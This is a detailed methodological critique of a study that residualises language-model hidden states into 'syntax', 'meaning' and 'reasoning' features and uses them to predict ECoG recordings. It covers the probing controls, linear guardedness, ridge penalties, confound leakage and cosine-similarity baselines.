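
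The syntax residual may score 0.589 because the regression removed nothing that distinguishes an oven from a refrigerator, which is a simpler explanation than leftover vocabulary. The probe reads only the last token, and both sentences in a pair end with the same word and a full stop. If layer 0 is free of context, the last token has the same layer-0 state in both sentences, so the regression subtracts the same vector from each. If every sentence in the set ends with a full stop, it subtracts that vector from all of them. A constant shift doesn't affect a linear probe with an intercept, so the syntax residual should then score exactly what the raw layer-6 state scores.

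The same reasoning applies to the syntax residual's good score on the syntax task. He et al. interpret this score as a sign that residualising preserves syntax, but the regression on layer 0 had almost nothing to remove on these sentences.

The reasoning residual is different, because by layer 20 the last token has absorbed information from the whole sentence and the regression can remove it. The regression may have removed too little because He and colleagues fitted the maps on podcast speech. If they applied the same maps to the benchmark sentences, the residual there could still correlate with the layer 20 hidden state. Alternatively, layers 21 to 30 may have computed new information about whether ovens heat food, even though the probe's accuracy had already levelled off.

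### What the "reasoning" residual contains

The reasoning residual is the part of the hidden state at layer 30 that cannot be linearly predicted from layer 20. He and colleagues attribute it to high-level reasoning, but each of the more than 5,000 words in the podcast has such a residual, including words like *the*, which give a listener little to infer. Between layers 20 and 30, a model trained to predict the next word may refine its prediction, resolve a pronoun or track the topic. The residual will include any of this that is not a linear function of the state at layer 20.

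The residual can easily hold something other than an inference. Suppose layer 20 stores two properties $a$ and $b$, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a later layer adds their product $ab$. The product is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $b$, so the regression predicts none of it and the residual is exactly $ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are two premises, $ab$ could be a conclusion. But if $a$ records whether a word is plural and $b$ whether it begins a sentence, the residual is still $ab$ and would not count as reasoning.

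He and colleagues suggest that the layers beyond 30 may encode discourse organisation or narrative planning. That is plausible, but a saturation layer does not rule out such processing starting earlier. If it starts at layer 25, it is part of the "reasoning" residual. The same problem affects the "meaning" residual, which is everything at layer 20 that layer 6 does not linearly predict. The probes tested this residual for the grammatical violations in the remaining BLiMP tests, but it may contain other syntactic information that those tests do not cover.

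The name therefore depends on the reasoning task, which uses the same facts as the meaning task. Misra and colleagues built the reasoning sentences from 13,888 animal pairs in COMPS-BASE. To infer that a wug can fly, a model has to combine the fact that robins fly with the fact that the wug is the robin. The meaning task tests only the first fact, while the reasoning task tests both together.

A general signal that separates true statements from false ones could explain success on both the reasoning and meaning tasks. If layers 21 to 30 strengthened such a signal, accuracy would rise on the reasoning task, where the model needs more layers to reach an answer, and the reasoning residual would score somewhat above chance on the meaning task. The results fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-14B's raw state scored 0.691 on the reasoning task. The reasoning residual is supposed to keep roughly that accuracy,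 so its reasoning score is probably within ten points of the 0.605 it scored on the meaning task.

If the true statement were always about the first nonsense word, a probe could learn that position and ignore the facts. The reasoning task rules this out because Misra et al. made versions with the distractor in either position. He et al. report 27,792 pairs, about twice 13,888, so they seem to have used both versions.

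"Layer 30 regressed on layer 20" is a clumsier name than "reasoning", but it claims only what the regression guarantees.

### Predicting brain recordings

The recordings come from *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025). Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on or inside the brain. Nine patients with electrodes implanted to monitor epilepsy listened to a 30-minute story from the podcast *This American Life*. They had 1,330 electrodes in total, which their doctors had positioned on clinical grounds. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* reports that 1,268 of these remained after excluding those with an imprecise location or too much noise.

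He and colleagues trained encoding models to predict high-gamma activity (70 to 200 hertz), which researchers use as an index of local neural activity. For each word, they used the signal from two seconds before onset to two seconds after, divided into 128 time points. They corrected the scores for the effect of word and syllable timing alone. They then shuffled each feature's vectors among the words 500 times and counted an electrode as responding to the feature if its real score exceeded the shuffled average by 3.95 standard deviations, a threshold that accounts for testing 1,268 electrodes.

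| Name | Vector | Peak relative to word onset | Responsive electrodes | Electrodes it dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Layer 0 | Shortly after | 93 | 42 |
| Syntax | Layer 6 regressed on layer 0 | Slightly before | 265 | 166 |
| Meaning | Layer 20 regressed on layer 6 | After | 290 | 161 |
| Reasoning | Layer 30 regressed on layer 20 | About 362 ms after | 238 | 128 |

A feature dominates an electrode if its peak score there, relative to the shuffled scores, is higher than those of the other three features. The last column adds up to 497 electrodes, of which the reasoning residual dominates about a quarter. These counts make the features look more separate than they are, because each electrode counts only towards its highest-scoring feature, however small the lead. Of the 238 electrodes that responded to the reasoning residual, 128 also responded to the meaning residual and 118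 to the syntax residual.

The lexicon and syntax vectors gave the highest correlations with brain activity, though the order in which the regressions removed information may have favoured them. He and colleagues also conclude that whole hidden states hide the contribution of reasoning. In support of this, 63 of the 238 reasoning electrodes did not respond to the raw state at layer 30. But this effect was not specific to reasoning, since larger shares of the syntax electrodes (80 of 265) and meaning electrodes (109 of 290) also did not respond to the raw state.

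They also claim that the reasoning residual accounts for activity that the other features do not explain. Each feature had its own encoding model, so this claim depends on the residuals being uncorrelated. Zada and colleagues recommend a more direct test, variance partitioning, which measures what a set of features adds to a model that already contains the others.

The late peak at 362 ms is the result that best fits the name "reasoning", since an inference should take longer than recognising a word. But later layers tend to match later brain activity even without residualising. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used the same podcast and recordings from nine patients. They predicted brain activity from each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL and found the time at which each layer predicted it best. In the inferior frontal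 gyrus, a region involved in language, layer number and peak time correlated at 0.85. The correlation was above 0.9 in two other language regions, but a fourth region, close to the early auditory cortex, showed no clear pattern. This analysis covered the 1,709 words GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly.

A vector from layer 30 should therefore peak later than vectors from layers 6 and 20, whatever it contains. Depth does not explain the whole order, because layer 0 peaked after layer 6. This exception makes sense if the syntax residual carries information about preceding words. The regression on layer 0 removes information about the current word, and the listener's brain is still responding to the previous words when the current one begins.

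He and colleagues instead interpret the early peak as a sign that the brain's prediction of upcoming words may be largely syntactic. Given what Schönmann and colleagues found about neighbouring words, supporting this interpretation requires controlling for the preceding words.

Electrodes that responded to the reasoning residual also lay outside the classical language regions, in the superior frontal gyrus and the visual cortex. In the visual cortex, their correlations were significantly higher than those of the electrodes that responded to each of the other features. He and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws on visual imagery and on processes that are not specific to language. However, they grouped electrodes by the feature they responded to, so the groups can contain different electrodes. A higher average therefore does not show that any one site responds more strongly to reasoning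 than to the other features. People can also picture a scene from a story without drawing an inference. He and colleagues note that the electrodes cover too little of the frontal regions, which is a serious gap in a study of reasoning.

Regional differences can also arise without any special role for reasoning. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, another ECoG study of people listening to a 30-minute story, found that the model layer that best predicted brain activity varied across brain regions.

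### Controls that would test the names

The uncertainty about the score of 0.605 would be fairly easy to reduce by making every noun appear equally often in true and false sentences. A bag-of-words model that adds up word weights would then perform at chance, and any remaining success of the reasoning residual would have to come from knowledge about how nouns and properties go together.

One could also remove the need for factual knowledge from the reasoning task. After the same definitions of *wug* and *dax*, the probe could classify "the wug is a robin" or "the dax is a robin" as true or false. This requires keeping track of two nonsense words across several sentences, but not knowing what robins can do. If a probe on the residual from regressing layer 30 on layer 20 did as well here as on the original task, "keeping track of who is what" would describe what the residual encodes better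 than "reasoning".

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with a probe that uses only the difference between the average hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They also trained probes on shuffled labels for comparison, and counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly better than these and ahead by at least five percentage points. If probes trained on shuffled labels score 0.5 on the meaning task, 0.589 and 0.605 both meet the five-point requirement.

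Li and Kim also tested their probes on the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical. At that point, the two sentences being compared may already contain different words, but both are still grammatical, so a probe that tells them apart must be detecting something other than grammar. They applied their probes to sentences that differ in plausibility or truth as well, on which a probe for grammaticality should fail. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and found that their probe was worse than the model's own probabilities at recognising implausible sentences, but better at recognising ungrammatical ones. The reasoning residual needs a similar test, using sentences that are true or false for reasons that involve no inference.

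A test of whether representations have been separated should not require classifiers to score exactly at chance. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics* (2023) describes models trained on text that contained only syntactic or only semantic features. Classifiers could still recover the syntactic category of words from the semantic models with 45% accuracy, and the semantic category from the syntactic models with about 25%, where chance was 16% for both. The features were separated before training, so the remaining overlap is probably due to correlations between syntactic and semantic categories in the language. These results could indicate how much overlap to expect when representations are as separate as the language allows.

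The most informative control would apply the same procedure to layers that the probes did not select. One could regress layer 16 on layer 6, layer 26 on layer 16 and layer 40 on layer 30, each pair ten layers apart, and run the residuals through the same probing tasks and encoding models. In a related test, Goldstein and colleagues asked whether early and late layers of GPT-2 XL predict brain activity only because they resemble layer 22, the best-predicting one, and found that these layers contribute information of their own. It is therefore not unusual for a residual to predict brain activity. If layer 40 regressed on layer 30 also peaked late and predicted activity in the visual cortex, those two findings would be evidence about depth in the network, and most of the support for a reasoning signal in the brain would be gone.

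## Is the removed information really gone?

A residual can be uncorrelated across tokens with an earlier state and still contain information about it. Suppose the earlier state takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the later state is its square. Their covariance is zero, so regressing the later state on the earlier one removes nothing, but whenever the later state is 0, the earlier state must also be 0. Regression removes only linearly accessible information about the earlier state, and it does not always remove all of that.

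### What zero covariance rules out

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing a property from hidden states, proves that zero covariance is equivalent to linear guardedness when the property consists of categories. Linear guardedness is the condition that no linear predictor of the property does better than a constant guess. The proof compares the average states of the categories. Let $p_j$ be the share of tokens in category $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. For any coordinate $x$ of the state,

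$$\mathrm{cov}(x, z_j) = p_j\,(\bar x_j - \bar x)$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the average of $x$ within the category and $\bar x$ is its average over all tokens. The covariances are all zero exactly when every category has the same average state. Any linear predictor then has the same average output for nouns as for verbs. Its outputs still vary from token to token, but this variation cannot lower the average loss if the loss is convex, as squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression are. The average of a convex loss within a category is at least as high as the loss at the average output, so a constant guess does at least as well. If the category averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the cross-entropy, so the states do not guard the property.

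The theorem covers probes trained in the usual way, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy. It does not cover a classifier that searches directly for the most accurate threshold, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose that four nouns have residuals of −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four verbs have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both groups average 0, but classifying positive residuals as nouns and negative ones as verbs gets six of the eight words right. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because its cross-entropy is lowest when the weight on the residual is zero.

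The theorem makes one of the checks described earlier less informative. Oota and colleagues regressed BERT's states on labels such as tense, then showed that the accuracy of linear probes for those labels fell to roughly chance. For a two-valued label, the algebra already guarantees this on the text used for fitting, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty. The result confirms that the regression worked as intended, but only a nonlinear probe could have tested whether information about tense remained.

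When researchers regress on an earlier hidden state, they remove a list of continuous numbers. *LEACE* extends the equivalence to this case, but only for squared error, so no linear regression can predict the earlier state from the residual. However, a probe may still be able to recover from the residual some properties that it could read from the earlier state.

To see why, let $q$ be any such property. Split it into the part that a linear function of the earlier state predicts and a remainder $u$, which is uncorrelated with the earlier state. If $y$ is a coordinate of the later state and $e$ is its residual, then

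$$\mathrm{cov}(e, q) = \mathrm{cov}(y, u)$$

The residual $e$ is uncorrelated with any linear function of the earlier state, so the predicted part of $q$ contributes nothing to $\mathrm{cov}(e,q)$. This leaves $\mathrm{cov}(e,u)$, which equals $\mathrm{cov}(y,u)$ because $u$ is uncorrelated with the prediction that the regression subtracted from $y$. The residual is therefore uncorrelated with the property only if the later state $y$ is uncorrelated with $u$.

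A property can remain after residualising even when a linear probe reads it perfectly from the earlier state. Swapping the two states in the four-token example shows this. The earlier state is now (−3, −1, 1, 3), and the later state is a label for whether each earlier value is negative or positive. The slope is 8/20, or 0.4.

| Token | Earlier state | Label, and later state | Prediction | Residual |
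|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The residual is uncorrelated with the earlier state, but its average is −0.2 for tokens with the label −1 and 0.2 for tokens with the label 1. A threshold of 0.4 on the residual classifies three of the four tokens correctly. The residual still contains information about the label because the label is a step function of the earlier state, which a straight line cannot fit exactly.

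The same could have happened in the study by He and colleagues. If layers 21 to 30 only sharpened an existing distinction between true and false sentences, some of that distinction would remain in the reasoning residual even after a perfect regression.

These guarantees cover only the tokens on which the regression was fitted. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define guardedness separately for a finite dataset and leave open how far it extends beyond that dataset. Inspecting covariances on the target text is a noisy check. The podcast story has 5,136 words and about 26 million pairs of a residual coordinate and an earlier coordinate. With that many words, even truly uncorrelated pairs would have sample correlations that typically differ from zero by 0.014, and by more if neighbouring words are alike. A more informative check is to train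 a regression on one part of the text to predict the earlier state from the residual, then score it on another part.

### What a ridge penalty leaves behind

With a ridge penalty, the residual keeps some covariance with the earlier state even on the fitting text. Rearranging the ridge solution for one coordinate $y$ of the later state, with coefficients $\beta$, gives

$$(X^\top X + \alpha I)\beta = X^\top y \quad\Rightarrow\quad X^\top(y - X\beta) = \alpha\beta$$

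The right-hand side was zero for ordinary least squares. It is now the penalty strength times the coefficients, so the residual covaries more with earlier coordinates whose coefficients are larger in magnitude.

In the original four-token example, the earlier state was (−1, −1, 1, 1), the later state was (−3, −1, 1, 3), and least squares gave a slope of 2. With α = 4, the slope is 8/(4 + 4), or 1, and the residual is (−2, 0, 0, 2). Its dot product with the earlier state is 4, which is α times the slope, and its correlation with the earlier state is 0.71. Here the penalised regression does no better than simply subtracting the earlier state, which gave the same residual.

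A penalty of 4 is large for four tokens, but small penalties can matter too, because ridge regression does not shrink all directions equally. Along a principal direction of the earlier state with variance $\sigma^2$, it leaves behind a fraction

$$\frac{\alpha}{n\sigma^2 + \alpha}$$

of what least squares would have removed, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With 160,000 tokens and α = 10,000, the fraction is 6% for a direction with a variance of 1 and 86% for a direction with a variance of 0.01. A feature that varies little from token to token can therefore stay almost intact while the regression removes the dominant features. A linear probe can still detect it by giving it a large weight, as long as other content does not drown it out.

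Cross-validation does not solve this problem, because it selects the α that best predicts the later state, and leaving low-variance directions alone may add little prediction error. Lowering α removes more information but increases the risk of overfitting. He and colleagues had about 30 times as many tokens as coordinates, so that risk was small enough for them to omit the penalty.

### Removing only the previous level

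A separate problem is that He and colleagues chained their regressions. They regressed layer 30 on layer 20 alone, so the normal equations don't guarantee that the residual is orthogonal to layers 6 and 0. If deeper layers retain earlier content, as He and colleagues assume, layer 20 is nearly as good a regressor as all three layers together. They assume this because probe accuracy stays stable in deeper layers once a feature has saturated.

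Let $q$ be a coordinate of layer 6, and let $u$ be the part of $q$ that layer 20 does not linearly predict. By the formula for $\mathrm{cov}(e,q)$, the reasoning residual is uncorrelated with $q$ exactly when layer 30 is uncorrelated with $u$. This means that whatever layer 6 contributes to layer 30 must be linearly available at layer 20. Stable accuracy on a few dozen grammatical tests is weak evidence for this. It shows that some grammatical distinctions remain readable, but the state at layer 6 has 5,120 coordinates and contains much else.

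A small counterexample shows what happens when the condition fails. Let $s$, $m$ and $r$ be independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, standing for syntax, meaning and reasoning, and let three successive states have one coordinate each:

$$H_1 = s, \qquad H_2 = s + m, \qquad H_3 = s + r$$

Regressing $H_2$ on $H_1$ gives a slope of 1 and leaves $m$, as intended. For the next regression, the covariance of $H_3$ and $H_2$ is 1 and the variance of $H_2$ is 2, so the slope is ½:

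$$E_2 = m, \qquad E_3 = (s+r) - \tfrac12(s+m) = r + \tfrac12 s - \tfrac12 m$$

The last residual should have been $r$. The actual residual has a variance of 1.5, a correlation with $s$ of $0.5/\sqrt{1.5}$, or 0.41, and a correlation with the middle residual of −0.41. It is uncorrelated with $H_2$, as the normal equations require, because the contributions of $s$ and $m$ cancel in the sum. Half of the syntax has survived, and the regression has introduced some meaning that $H_3$ did not contain.

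A model could compute $s+r$ from $s+m$ even if the middle state doesn't distinguish $s$ from $m$, because attention could supply the missing information from another token. The middle state may also hold the information in a nonlinear form. If $s$ and $m$ are each +1 or −1 and the middle state is $s+2m$, its four possible values identify both, so a feed-forward layer can recover $s$. A linear regression cannot, so the correlation between the last residual and $s$ rises to 0.60.

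The problem disappears if the middle state keeps $s$ and $m$ in separate coordinates. With $H_2 = (s, m)$, regressing $H_3$ on $H_2$ gives a slope of 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second, and the residual is exactly $r$. More generally, it is enough that some linear function of the middle state recovers $s$. A state with 5,120 coordinates can keep many features recoverable in this way. But models do not always keep early content linearly recoverable. In Li and Subramani's Turkish experiments, for example, linear probes for a word's dictionary form lost most of their accuracy in the later layers.

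Researchers can check the condition on real data by training a regression to predict the states at layers 0 and 6 from the reasoning residual, and scoring it on held-out text. If the regression explains any of the variance in those states, the residual still contains early content. A more thorough remedy is to regress layer 30 on layers 0, 6 and 20 together. With 15,360 regressors fitted on 160,000 tokens, this would remove about 10% of the variation in an unrelated state by chance. It would take only modest computing time, since each of He and colleagues' regressions took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. If the joint residual gave the same probe scores and brain predictions as the chained one, the shortcut would be harmless.

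### When removed content predicts something else

A regression may fail to remove a dependency that matters for brain recordings, even if it satisfies the normal equations exactly on the text being analysed. The clearest evidence comes from Schönmann and colleagues, who found that word embeddings could still predict the sound of the preceding word after that word's embedding had been regressed out.

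Their test used what they call passive control systems, such as the sound of the recording, which encode the story but cannot anticipate anything. If the embedding of an upcoming word predicts the sound that came before it, the regression must be exploiting regularities in the language. The same regularities could explain why the embedding predicts earlier brain activity, even if the listener anticipated nothing.

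Schönmann and colleagues ran the test on three sets of material. The largest was ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, with 85,719 words, which three people heard during magnetoencephalography. The second was four stories in computer-generated speech, with 7,745 words and recordings from 27 people. The third was the podcast story that He and colleagues also used. They represented each word by a GPT-2 hidden state, by a GloVe vector, which is the same wherever the word occurs, or by a random vector assigned to the word. They described the sound by nine numbers, the average energy in eight frequency bands and the overall loudness envelope. They then used cross-validated ridge regressions to predict these numbers from the word representations, at time points up to two seconds before the word began.

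Before any correction, all three kinds of vector predicted both the earlier embeddings and the earlier sound. After the regression, they predicted only the sound. In the two sets with natural speech, they predicted it better when the upcoming word was predictable, a pattern that researchers had taken as a sign of anticipation in the brain.

The formula for $\mathrm{cov}(e,q)$ shows how this is possible. Here $q$ is the sound of the preceding word, and $u$ is the part of that sound that is not a linear function of the preceding word's embedding. For the random vectors, $u$ is bound to be substantial, because they encode nothing about how a word sounds and have only 300 coordinates for a far larger vocabulary. If the current word is correlated with $u$, the residual predicts the sound.

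Removing repeated word pairs did not help either. For the podcast, keeping only the first occurrence of each pair cut the text by a fifth, but random vectors still predicted the preceding sound. The dependencies therefore go beyond fixed combinations such as *Sherlock Holmes*. Function words, for instance, are short and tend to occur before particular kinds of word.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested a stronger removal and interpreted it differently. They removed the embeddings of the eight preceding words, about two seconds of speech, and found that the prediction of brain activity before word onset stayed largely the same. They concluded that correlations between neighbouring embeddings cannot explain this prediction. That is true of linear correlations, but it does not support their broader claim to have controlled for regularities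 in the stimulus, because the embeddings are only one representation of the words and the brain also responds to how the words sound.

Azizpour and colleagues nevertheless agree, based on a different test, that the early signal is not anticipation. They trained a regression to predict brain activity about 300 milliseconds after word onset from embeddings, then applied it to earlier activity. It worked only within a narrow window before onset, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the early signal. If the brain had activated the upcoming word in advance, the regression should have worked over a longer period. Because this test compares brain activity at different times, it does not depend on having removed every relation between the words.

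The same limit applies to the brain predictions of He and colleagues. Regressing layer 30 on layer 20 leaves a residual that is at best uncorrelated with layer 20, but the recordings may reflect the sound, length or frequency of words in ways that are not linear functions of layer 20. He and colleagues included the timing of words and syllables in every encoding model, but not the sound itself. They could test whether the reasoning residual predicts the nine acoustic numbers for the current and preceding words. If it does, its ability to predict brain activity, particularly near the auditory cortex, need not involve reasoning.

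### When the removal adds information

Residualising can even add information to a state that did not contain it. The context-free embedding of *sheep* is the same whether the word is singular or plural. Regressing the embeddings of all nouns on grammatical number and subtracting the predictions shifts singular and plural *sheep* differently, so the word now has two vectors. A linear probe for number still fails, because singular and plural nouns now have the same average vector. But a nonlinear probe that learns both vectors for each ambiguous word can identify the word's number, which it could not do from the original embeddings.

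The research group EleutherAI gives the general reason in a blog post on erasing labelled properties. The residual is a function of both the hidden state and the property, because the regression uses the property to decide what to subtract. It can therefore add information about the property, which a function of the state alone cannot do. The post proves that the least-squares residual, with the average restored, makes the smallest change to the states that leaves them uncorrelated with the property, but even this change can carry information about the property. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on such residuals often recovered the property better than networks trained on the original data.

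Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, measured how large the effect can be. Medical researchers often regress every feature on a confound, such as age, before training a classifier. As an extreme case, Hamdan and colleagues used the target itself as the confound, so the regression removed from each feature exactly what the classifier was supposed to predict. One of their datasets describes bank customers, and the task is to predict who will subscribe to a term deposit. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random subscriber above a random non-subscriber, so 0.5 is chance.

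A small decision tree reached an AUC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after the target had been regressed out of them. The features had hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions. To rule out that the rise came from a real signal the linear effect had masked, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers, which destroys any relation to the target. The tree then scored 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it, so the regression itself must have added the information about the target.

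Suppose a binary feature is 1 for 51% of subscribers and 50% of non-subscribers, and 0 for the rest. Residualising it on the target, subscription status, subtracts each group's average. Subscribers then have the values −0.51 and 0.49, and non-subscribers have −0.50 and 0.50. The two groups alternate when these values are sorted, so a decision tree with two levels of questions can separate them perfectly. A logistic regression gives the feature a weight of zero because the group averages are now equal. In a heart-disease dataset, Hamdan and colleagues found that such tiny differences raised a tree's AUC from 0.74 to 0.99 and shrank the tree from 117 nodes to 5.

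Continuous features can also leak the removed information if their distributions differ in shape between groups. If one group has values in two clusters and the other has values in a single cluster, subtracting each group's average can move the single cluster into the gap between the two. The averages then match, but a nonlinear classifier can still identify the second group by its middle values. The effect grows with the number of features. In a simulation with 100 skewed features unrelated to the target, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, explained 23% of the target's variance after removal, but none when the features were normally distributed.

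Real confounds are weaker than the target, but they can leak too. Hamdan and colleagues tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. Regressing out a depression score, age, sex and education raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.86. With the depression score as the only confound, the AUC was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when the speech features had been shuffled.

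Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*. They used 264 speech features to predict 66 cognitive test scores for 231 people, after regressing out sex, age and education. The best result was an $R^2$ of 0.26 for a timed test, but about one in five runs with shuffled speech features did at least as well. Without this check, they could have attributed the result to the attention that both speech and the test require. Using ridge regression to remove sex, age and education made almost no difference.

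Whether a probe can exploit leaked information depends mainly on whether the probe is linear. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, which fits the theorem in *LEACE*, but a small neural network improved after removal on seven of their ten benchmark datasets. A linear probe on residuals from ordinary least squares is therefore fairly safe, but a neural-network probe is not, and small traces can accumulate across the thousands of coordinates in a hidden state. The risk is clearest when researchers regress states on labels. It also exists when they regress one state on another, because the subtraction can bring back content that the later state had lost, as it did with $m$ in the chained example.

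A linear probe with more than two classes can reveal a property that no linear predictor can recover directly. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with points in the four quadrants of a plane. If opposite quadrants share a label and are equally common, both labels have the same average, and no linear predictor trained on the label beats a constant guess. But a four-class linear classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) always identifies the right quadrant, and therefore the label, by choosing the vector with the largest dot product. Choosing the largest of several linear scores is a nonlinear step. The predictions of a linear probe for 17 parts of speech could therefore reveal a property that linear predictors cannot recover from the residual. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this cannot happen with two-class probes.

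Hamdan and colleagues recommend comparing performance with and without the removal. If a probe improves after the removal, the cause may be leakage or a signal that the confound had masked. Shuffling each coordinate of the hidden state among the tokens, then residualising and retraining the probe, helps to distinguish the two. A score above chance is evidence of leakage.

A chance-level score is weaker evidence about whether the removed information is gone. In one simulation, the feature and the target were related only through a two-valued confound, yet removing the confound raised $R^2$ from 0.29 to 0.42. Shuffling within each confound group revealed this leak, but ordinary shuffling did not, because the leak depended on how the feature was distributed within each group. This check is unavailable when the confound is a hidden state with 5,120 continuous coordinates, because there are no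 such groups to shuffle within.

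## What does a cosine similarity near zero show?

He et al. report that cosine similarity drops from 0.751 between layers 20 and 30 to at most 0.045 between residuals. They treat this drop as evidence of disentanglement that complements their algebraic argument about covariance. But two vectors can have a cosine near zero even when one completely determines the other, and a drop of this size can occur even if no information about the text is removed.

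### Perpendicular but dependent, uncorrelated but parallel

Let $z$ be a number that varies from token to token and averages zero, such as a score for how positive a passage is. Suppose that one vector stores it in the first coordinate and another stores it in the second:

$$x = (z, 0), \qquad y = (0, z)$$

Suppose each token has two vectors, $x=(z,0)$ and $y=(0,z)$. Their dot product is $z\cdot 0 + 0\cdot z = 0$, so their cosine similarity is zero at every token. But $y$ is a linear function of $x$, so a linear regression of $y$ on $x$ leaves no residual, and a probe can recover the same information from either vector.

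For the opposite case, let $s$ and $t$ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and let both vectors use the same axis:

$$x = (s, 0), \qquad y = (t, 0)$$

The covariance is zero, and knowing $s$ doesn't help predict $t$. But the cosine similarity is always 1 or −1. He and colleagues average absolute values, so their measure would be 1, the highest possible overlap, for two vectors that share no information.

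The two measures disagree because they depend on different covariances. For vectors that average zero, the average dot product over $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\cdot y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{cov}\big(x^{(j)}, y^{(j)}\big)$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$th coordinate of $x$. The sum pairs the first coordinate with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two states with 5,120 coordinates each have about 26 million covariances between them, and this sum includes only 5,120. In the first example, the only nonzero covariance is between the first coordinate of $x$ and the second of $y$, which the dot product ignores.

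Vectors are uncorrelated across tokens only if all 26 million covariances are zero. Even then, only the average dot product has to be zero. In the second example, positive and negative products cancel in the average, but their absolute values cannot.

Within a single hidden state, too, a concept can be relevant to a classifier's score even when the vectors for the two are perpendicular. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove this for three or more dimensions in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. They consider an image classifier whose score is the dot product of a hidden state with a weight vector, while the dot product with a second vector measures how much of a concept, such as "stripes", the state contains. If the first two coordinates of every state are equal, for example, a score that uses only the first is identical to a concept measure that uses only the second.

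This matters for the brain recordings because He and colleagues want residuals that contribute non-overlapping signals. A linear encoding model would predict the same brain activity from $(z,0)$ as from $(0,z)$. Only the covariances can show whether two residuals overlap in this sense.

### Baselines for the drop from 0.751 to 0.045

In a space with many dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. To see how nearly, fix one vector and draw the direction of the other at random. By symmetry, their cosine behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $d$ coordinates sum to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For large $d$ its distribution is close to normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations. The average absolute cosine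 is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

which is 0.011 for $d = 5{,}120$.

The highest average among the residuals, 0.045, is four times as large. Hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, which could produce this excess without any overlap. For example, unrelated vectors that vary evenly in only about 310 dimensions would also average 0.045. A better baseline would pair each token's meaning residual with the reasoning residual of a randomly chosen different token. If these mismatched pairs also averaged 0.045, the figure would reflect only how the residuals are distributed.

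The starting value of 0.751 needs a baseline too. Hidden states tend to cluster around a common direction, a property called anisotropy, and this alone can produce high cosines. Suppose that two states are $\mu + e$ and $\mu + f$, where $\mu$ is the same for every token and $e$ and $f$ are unrelated. If $\mu$ makes up 75% of the squared length of each state, then

$$\cos(\mu+e,\ \mu+f) \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\lVert e\rVert^2} = 0.75$$

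because the other dot products are close to zero. Subtracting the shared average leaves $e$ and $f$, with an absolute cosine of about 0.011 if they spread evenly over 5,120 dimensions. The cosine has then dropped from 0.75 to almost nothing, although $\mu$ carried no information that distinguishes one token from another.

Drops of this size occur in practice. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed vectors for mathematical concepts such as *group* and *metric space* by averaging a model's states over texts about each concept and subtracting a baseline average. When the baseline came from a single comparison set of texts, the vectors of different concepts had an average cosine of 0.68 to 0.84 in the four models tested. The average cosine fell to about 0.00 when the baseline was instead the average over all the concepts.

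That result is partly arithmetic. Vectors that sum to zero cannot have a positive average dot product with one another, so an average of signed cosines near zero can hide individual pairs that overlap strongly. He and colleagues avoid this problem by taking absolute values, but this does not remove the effect of the shared average. They used the software library scikit-learn, which includes an intercept in regressions by default. If they kept the intercept, their residuals average roughly zero while the raw states do not, so comparing cosines before and after residualising combines its effect with that of centring.

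The shared average probably does not explain all of the 0.751 cosine. A token's layer-30 state is its layer-20 state plus the vectors added in between, so the two should resemble each other for reasons specific to that token. Comparing mismatched tokens would separate the two causes here as well. If the layer-20 state of one token and the layer-30 state of another also had a cosine near 0.75, most of the original overlap would come from the shared average.

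Rotating one layer can also lower a cosine. Suppose we multiply every layer-30 state $h$ by a rotation matrix $R$ and leave layer 20 alone. A probe that used the weights $w$ can now use $Rw$ and give the same output, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h$. The rotated weights have the same length, so a ridge penalty has the same effect. Regressing the rotated states on layer 20 gives the old residual multiplied by $R$, and if the covariances with layer 20 were all zero, they remain zero. An encoding model also makes the same predictions.

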